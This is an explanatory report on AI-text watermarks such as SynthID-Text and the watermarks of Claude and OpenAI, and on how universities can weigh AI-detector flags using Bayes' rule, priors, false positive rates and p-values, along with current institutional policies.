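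Preserving the distribution of a single response is a weaker property than staying undetectable across many responses. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), an observer who can query the model repeatedly can detect four well-known schemes, including one that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Christ and colleagues say Aaronson's scheme stays hidden only as long as nobody sees two responses that share a long enough run of text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) keeps the stricter standard, requiring that no efficient adversary who chooses the prompts can tell the marked model's responses from ordinary ones.

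### SynthID-Text and the watermarks of 2026

Companies now use keyed watermarks on a very large scale. In May 2024, Google DeepMind extended SynthID, its watermarking system, to text in the Gemini app and website (Google DeepMind, 2024). SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores computed from the key and the preceding words to decide each match. In its distribution-preserving form, the key decides which candidate wins, but each token's probability, averaged over keys, is the same as without the watermark.

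PPC Land (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act then made marking compulsory from August 2, 2026, and gave providers until December 2 to make older systems comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable in such text than in very long text, and it lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts.

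Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, in which the key and a few preceding words replace the usual source of randomness. Google earlier tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This test is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm quality, but it didn't examine whether a determined observer with many responses could detect the watermark.

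The detectors are much harder to obtain than the watermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nearly twenty Claude models that support the watermark, including Claude Fable 5.2, but the detector is in a private preview for eligible organisations. These include educational organisations, so a university might get access even if an individual instructor couldn't. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, people who appear to be Google staff first denied and then confirmed that text from the Gemini API carries the watermark. According to a later reply, no public tool can check for it.

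OpenAI announced its own watermark in October 2026. The watermark, called textGrain, is coming first to users in the European Union, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%.

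That FPR is still high for an accusation. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector would catch about 29% of marked passages at an FPR of one in 10,000. If the evidence builds up evenly over longer text, it would catch more than 99% of marked 800-token essays at the same FPR.

On unedited text from current models, style-based detectors already do at least as well as watermarks. Pangram detected all the passages that Epoch AI generated from short prompts, though these were much longer than 200 tokens, which gave it more evidence. But a watermark doesn't depend on the model writing differently from people, so it could keep working if style-based detectors failed.

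### Providers, word choices and rewriting

A watermark exists only if the company running the model adds it, and it helps only people who can have the text checked. Srinivasan points out that anyone who downloads an open model may be able to turn off its watermark. So a text without a detectable watermark could still come from a model that doesn't add one.

Watermarking also requires the model to have real choices to make. If a prompt has only one possible response, Christ and colleagues note, any mark would change that response and so be detectable. Srinivasan describes a children's story as easy to watermark, code and mathematics homework as harder, and the Declaration of Independence as impossible. In the scoring method of Christ and colleagues, watermarking a choice where the model gives one option a 99% probability raises the expected score by only 0.056. Over 400 such choices, the increase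 is about 22, roughly one standard deviation of the total score for unmarked text.

Convergence on human writing wouldn't remove these choices, because human writing is unpredictable too. By the scaling-law fits discussed earlier, its entropy is about 1.7 nats per token. If a model matched that, watermarking 200 tokens would raise the expected score by about 340 points. With 17 bits per token, the score of unmarked text would have a standard deviation of about 58, so marked text would score almost six standard deviations above the unmarked average. A real chat model may leave less room for a watermark, since post-training tends to make its text more predictable.

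Rewriting weakens the signal because the key didn't influence the new words. If a person who doesn't know the key replaces half of the 400 choices in the 60% example, the expected number of matches falls from 240 to 220. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate for 200-token passages falls from about 80% to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every undetectable watermark can be removed.

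A clear match is evidence that the model processed the text, but the model may not have written it. A student who drafts an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will submit a fully marked essay, because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a mark may appear even when Claude only proofread a human text, although Anthropic says a few corrections will often be too little to detect.

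Each company's detector also finds only that company's mark, as T. J. Thomson, a media researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age. An instructor who doesn't know which model a student might have used would have to try several detectors. If five independent detectors each had a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would flag an honest essay would be almost 5%. Companies that signed the European code have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. A combined check will need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%.

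## From a detector's score to a verdict on one document

An instructor whose detector has flagged an essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. The detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written essays it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written essays it flags. To calculate the probability that AI wrote the flagged essay, the instructor also needs a prior, which is the probability that AI wrote it before taking the flag into account. Universities disagree about whether anyone can supply one.

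### Bayes' rule and the strength of a flag

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (TPR/FPR).

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detector's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (TPR/FPR). If a detector catches 90% of AI text and flags 1% of human text, the ratio is 90. With a prior of 10%, the odds that a document is AI-written are 1/9 before the flag and 1/9 × 90 = 10 after it, which is a probability of about 91%. Counting essays gives the same answer. If AI wrote 100 essays out of 1,000, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 90 of the 99 flags are correct.

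| Prior | After a flag, FPR 1% | After a flag, FPR 10% | After no flag, FPR 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.1% |

If AI wrote 1% of the essays, a flag from the better detector is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In every 1,000 essays, the detector flags nine of the ten written by AI and about ten of the 990 written by people.

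A low false positive rate (FPR) makes a given flag unlikely to be wrong only if AI use is common enough among the essays tested. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, came close to ignoring this condition in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, where it used an FPR below 1% to support its claim that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is".

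A flag from the detection tool that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 was weak evidence of AI writing. The 26% that Silva calls the tool's accuracy was its true positive rate, according to Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023), and its false positive rate was 9%. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore 2.9, which would raise a 10% prior probability of AI writing to 24%.

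Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, object that AI detection rests on probabilities nobody can verify. According to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), they use the same 90% detection and 1% false-positive rates and find that the probability that a flagged document is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI. Mount Royal's working group concludes that a detector score can't meet the university's standard of proof for misconduct, the balance of probabilities.

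If the error rates are right, a flag can support a verdict even when the exact prior is unknown. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flagged document is more likely than not to be AI-written whenever the prior is above 1.1%, and at least 95% likely whenever the prior is above about 17%. A university may not know its exact share of AI-written documents and still be confident that it exceeds 1.1%. But if the false positive rate is really 10%, these thresholds rise to 10% and 68%, so an error in the false positive rate can matter more than uncertainty about the prior.

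### Exact scores and bare flags

A detector flags every score above its threshold, whether borderline or extreme. Suppose human and AI scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector has the same 90% TPR and 1% FPR. An essay that just reaches the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, while an essay with the average AI score has a ratio of about 670. With a 10% prior, the first essay has a 42% probability of being AI-written and the second has a 99% probability.

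An instructor would therefore do better to use the score than the flag, if somebody has measured how often human and AI essays get scores close to it. The score alone can't replace that measurement. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, the best threshold for Pangram's score ranged from almost 0 to 1, depending on the genre. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the audit's equal mix of human and AI passages, a threshold of 0.5 would be best in every genre. This is only modest evidence against reading the score as a probability, because Pangram separated the passages so well that many thresholds would have worked almost equally well.

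Even an accurate probability depends on a prior, which here is the assumed share of essays written by AI. If a developer calibrated a detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, the probability that an essay with that score was AI-written would be about 84%. If AI wrote only 1% of them, it would be 33%.

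Some detectors report a share of the text rather than a probability. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* explains that its percentage is the share of a document's prose that the detector judges to be AI-generated, so a result of 40% doesn't mean that the student has a 60% chance of being innocent. Turnitin replaces results from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because its tests found more false positives in that range. The "98% AI-generated" that Schnell's instructor reads could be either a share or a probability.

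### Error rates for different writers and texts

The false positive rate in Bayes' rule has to be the rate for writers and texts like the one in question. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI text and 1% of human essays overall, but 10% of human essays by students from a particular group. For a student in that group, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a 10% prior probability of AI use to only 50%.

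The best-known evidence on such gaps comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 2023 study *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to Mount Royal University's summary, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays were not flagged by any detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) adds that one detector flagged nearly 98%. At an FPR of 61.3%, even a detector that caught every AI essay would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

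The probable cause was predictability. The chapter version of the study, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them. So these detectors were more likely to clear a second-language writer who had used ChatGPT than one who hadn't.

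The study is strong evidence against those seven detectors, but it is small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as first language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoid these group differences in *Style as a Confound* by comparing two versions of the same document. They took 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers from an editing company's records and ran 13 open detectors on each manuscript before and after a native speaker edited it.

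On documents from 2018 to 2022, the FPR ranged from 0.0% to 100%. The table shows a selection.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits moved Fast-DetectGPT's scores toward "AI-written" and MAGE's toward "human-written", although the author and content hadn't changed. Larger edits tended to move the scores further. Style alone can therefore change a verdict, and honest writers can't rely on polishing their English to avoid being flagged.

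The results also show that a high FPR on second-language writing isn't inevitable, since several detectors flagged almost nothing. But a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero, so an instructor also needs to know how much AI text these detectors catch in such manuscripts, which Park and colleagues didn't measure. They had no comparison group of native speakers, so a detector that flagged everything may just have had a badly set threshold. They tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company.

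Turnitin has reported no statistically significant bias against English learners in its detector. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company found a significant gap only in texts shorter than 300 words, and it now requires at least that many. This evidence about longer essays is useful, but it comes from the seller, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal. The same paper describes the existing evidence on autistic writers as anecdotal.

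The risk of a false positive also depends on the kind of text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites work by Dalalah and Dalalah in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because they are formal and formulaic.

A university could measure the relevant FPR itself. If it ran a detector on 300 essays that second-language students wrote before ChatGPT and got no flags, it could be 95% confident that the FPR for such essays was below 1%. If it got one or two flags, it could collect a larger sample to find out whether the FPR was below 1%.

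### The choice of prior

Turnitin's figures give a rough idea of how much the prior can vary. It found that AI had generated at least 80% of the text in 14.8% of English-language submissions between October 2025 and February 2026, up from 3.3% in mid-2023. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a 14.8% prior becomes a 94% posterior, and a 3.3% prior becomes 75%. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* reports that the rate in American higher education is twice the rate in Britain and Australia.

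These flag rates differ from the true AI shares because they include false positives and omit AI-written text that the detector missed. They are also averages over very different courses. Suppose 10% of all essays at a university are AI-written, but the share is 30% for take-home essays and 1% for essays written in a supervised room. A flagged essay then has a 97% probability of being AI-written if it was take-home and 48% if it was supervised. The comparison group could also be last year's answers to the same question, or the same student's earlier work. A narrower group fits the case better, but there is less data about it, and there is no statistical rule for choosing the right group.

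The prior also depends on why someone checked the document. If an instructor tests every essay, a natural prior is the share of AI-written essays in the class. If the instructor tests only essays that already look suspicious, the prior should be higher, but the detector's flag may add less evidence than it seems to.

Suppose 60% of AI essays and 5% of human essays sound formulaic to the instructor, which gives that impression a likelihood ratio of 12. Suppose also that the detector reacts to the same quality, so that the 1% of human essays it wrongly flags are all formulaic. It then flags 20% of formulaic human essays. If it flags 95% of formulaic AI essays, the flag multiplies the impression's ratio by only 4.75, for a combined ratio of 57. This is lower than the flag's own ratio of 90, so the impression adds nothing to the flag. With a 10% prior, the probability that the essay is AI-written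 is 86%, whereas multiplying 12 by 90 would give a ratio of 1,080 and a probability of 99%.

There is a strong argument for using an AI share as the prior. Every verdict based on a flag assumes some prior, and someone who treats a flag from this detector as 99% certain has assumed, without checking, that half the essays are AI-written. If the AI share and the error rates are right for the essays tested, about 91% of the essays given a 91% probability will be AI-written. A university can use that to predict how many innocent students its policy will accuse.

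The objection to using a base rate is that it judges students by what other people did. Two students could submit essays with the same score and get different verdicts because one had less honest classmates. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in 1977 in which 499 people paid to enter a rodeo and 1,000 were in the seats. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong to hold any of them liable on that basis. Similarly, if AI wrote 60% of the essays in a class, every student would fail a balance-of-probabilities test before anyone had read an essay.

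The objection is hardest to dismiss when the group is one a student can't leave, such as people from a particular country. But it is much stronger against using the AI share as evidence of guilt than against using it to design a policy. A university could use the share to choose a threshold, or to decide whether to run a detector at all, and give a misconduct panel only the likelihood ratio. The panel would still need a prior, but could base it on facts about the student's own case.

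### P-values from human reference texts

One way to limit false accusations without a prior is to compare a text directly with human writing. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, published in January, collected more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT's release, in eight categories such as news, medicine and academic writing. Their detector compares the score of a new text with the scores of m human reference texts in the same category and reports

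p = (1 + number of reference texts with a higher score)/(m + 1).

If a new text outscores all m reference texts, its p-value is 1/(m + 1), the smallest possible. With 99 references, that minimum is 0.01, which is too large to support a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

This controls false positives because a human-written text from the same population as the references is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 texts. Its chance of coming first out of 100 is 1%, however the scores are distributed. A rule that flags p-values of 0.01 or less therefore has an average FPR of at most 1%, as long as tied scores count in the writer's favour. Zhou and colleagues prove only that the FPR approaches the chosen level as m grows, but the ranking argument holds for any m.

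The 1% false positive rate (FPR) is an average over both the references a researcher happens to draw and the writers. With 99 references, there is about a 5% chance of drawing a set that makes the true FPR higher than 3%. More references reduce this risk, but they don't remove the differences between writers. The FPR could average 1% even if it were 0.5% for 95% of students and 10.5% for the remaining 5%.

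A guarantee for one student would require reference essays written by that student. If an instructor has ten essays that the student wrote under supervision, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%. Reaching 1% would take 99 essays, all of which would have to resemble the new one in subject, length and the student's skill level.

In tests on their eight categories, Zhou and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and got between 0% and 2.7%. The 2.7% was for news. The published rates fit samples of 150 texts, so the detector probably flagged four human-written news articles, which could be chance. At the same setting, it caught between 83% and 99% of the AI text.

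They also tried the detector on RAID, a benchmark from other researchers, with 2,000 human texts and 2,000 by GPT-4.

| Target FPR | Actual FPR on RAID | AI texts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 45.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 90.6% |

The 12.7% is too far above 10% to be due to chance in a sample of 2,000. Zhou and colleagues fairly call it a slight inflation, but it shows that the guarantee can fail when the references come from a different population than the texts being tested. If a user doesn't name a category, the detector reports the largest of the eight p-values. This protects human writers whose text falls in any of the eight categories, but not others.

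A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of comparable human texts would score as high or higher, not that the writer has a 1% chance of being innocent. On RAID, the 1% setting was about 64 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one (45.0% versus 0.7%). If the prior probability that AI wrote a text were 1%, a flag would raise it to about 39%, leaving a 61% chance that the writer is innocent.

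### Repeated testing

Even a detector with a well-controlled FPR produces many false flags when a university tests every essay. At an FPR of 1%, it wrongly flags about ten of every 1,000 honest essays. If the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of getting at least one false flag. To keep that chance to 1%, the university would need an FPR of about 0.025% per essay, which would require at least 3,999 references under the p-value method.

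The errors probably aren't independent, because a student brings the same habits to every essay. Suppose the detector has an FPR of 20% for one student in 20 and zero for everyone else, which again averages 1%. Over 40 essays, only 5% of honest students would get a false flag, rather than 33%, but those students would get about eight each. A panel that treated the eight flags as independent would wrongly see overwhelming evidence of guilt, because the same writing style caused all of them.

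The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* cites reports that about 6,000 students in Australia were accused based on detection tools, and that many of the accusations later proved wrong. We can't calculate the false positive rate from this count, because that requires the number of honest essays tested, but the count gives a sense of how many people a policy can affect.

### What "AI-written" means for edited text

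Bayes' rule with two sources assumes that either a person or a model wrote the whole essay, but many students do something in between. Suppose that, in one course, AI writes 10% of essays outright, students write another 20% themselves and have AI polish them, and the other 70% involve no AI. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays, 60% of the polished ones and 1% of those with no AI. The 60% is close to the rate at which Pangram flagged AI rewrites of human abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues.

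AI would have written 41% of the flagged essays, students would have written 55% and polished them with AI, and only 3% would involve no AI. The detector would almost always be right that AI had played some part. But if the course allows polishing, more than half of the accusations would be wrong, because those students wrote their own essays.

Researchers have no consistent definition of AI-written text, according to *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025). One definition the paper quotes covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a human essay with machine-corrected grammar. Zhou and colleagues trained their detector on AI text that included rewritten and polished versions of human passages. In their test, the abstract of a 2021 paper got a p-value of 0.412. After GPT-5 rewrote the abstract, the detector's website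 showed 0.0000, which must be rounded, since the formula can't produce zero. The second result correctly indicated that a model had chosen the words, but the mathematics in the abstract was still the work of two people.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict limit on the false positive rate (FPR), partly so that light help from a program such as Grammarly is unlikely to cause a flag. A higher threshold should reduce such flags, but the limit doesn't guarantee that they will be rare, because it applies only to text that people wrote without any AI. A detector can meet the limit and still flag most essays polished with such a program.

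A panel also can't safely use a percentage for the whole document to distinguish light use of AI from heavy use. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin. The results suggest that the tool may overstate light use and understate heavy use.

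Rules on AI use can also differ between courses. In a letter to MIT faculty, *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, Levy (2026) confirmed that there would be no institute-wide requirements for class policies on AI that autumn. The same polished paragraph could therefore be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another, and it is impossible to determine which from the text alone.

### How universities treat a flag in 2026

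Turnitin tells instructors not to use its AI detector's result as the "sole basis for adverse actions" against a student. In *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?*, it recommends using the score to start a conversation about the student's writing.

Many universities have gone further. In August, a committee at MIT (2026) recommended against relying on detectors at all. It accepts that some are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text, but expects them to miss lighter uses, such as an AI-written outline or a section edited by AI. It also expects students to respond by using ever better tools to disguise AI text. It adds that policing damages trust and that even a low FPR can seriously harm individual students. MIT's Committee on Discipline doesn't consider a detector's output sufficient evidence by itself.

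Washington State University has tried using detection alongside other evidence. Its *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* says of evidence in AI cases that "no single item is expected to stand alone", and its review board looks for patterns across several sources. According to Mount Royal University, a third of the AI cases that reached the board between 2023 and 2025 were dismissed because a detector's result was the only evidence. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors in February that the university had ended its contract for the tool. He listed six other research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that had banned its use in integrity cases.

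The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's AI detector but limits how its results can be used. Under its *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, a high score prompts further investigation, in which the university may ask the student for drafts or an explanation of the essay's argument. Its staff guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, suggests using the detector only on texts over 300 words, concentrating on results of 20% or more, and taking care in disciplines with formulaic prose.

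Practice elsewhere is harsher. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that many institutions treat detector scores as evidence of misconduct, and that some set a score above which they may take disciplinary action.

A single score arguably deserves considerable weight. Even if Pangram's true FPR was 0.15%, its results in the Chicago audit imply a likelihood ratio of about 650, so a flag would raise a 1% prior to 87%. Few instructors could do as well by reading, since in the study by Russell and colleagues, people who rarely wrote with chatbots flagged half of the human articles. A university that rejects every detector result but lets instructors act on their own sense of a student's style may accuse more innocent people.

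Courts don't necessarily correct such mistakes. Mondaq's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* describes an American university that expelled a doctoral student named Yang after a professor decided that his exam answers didn't match his earlier writing and contained ideas not covered in class. The court dismissed his complaint because he had received detailed notice, help from an advocate, and a chance to present evidence and appeal. The ruling was about procedure and didn't settle whether he had used AI.

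The case against acting on one score is stronger, mainly because the ratio of 650 applies only to unedited AI text and to human passages like those in the audit, and nobody can confirm from a single essay that the student's writing resembles those passages. Universities also can't check a flag against a copied source, as an instructor and a student can with plagiarism, so a wrong flag looks the same as a right one. And if disciplinary action depends on a known score, students have a reason to run their essays through a disguising program until they pass, so the students who get caught will increasingly be careless or honest ones.

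A second piece of evidence can help a great deal if it is independent of the prose style. Suppose a flag has raised the probability that an essay is AI-written to 50%, and the instructor asks the student to explain the essay. If 60% of students who submitted AI essays do badly, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own, a bad performance raises the probability to 86% and a good one lowers it to 31%. These rates are invented, and a student who is nervous or speaking a second language might do badly more often than 10% of the time, so the conversation's error rate needs the same scrutiny as the detector's.
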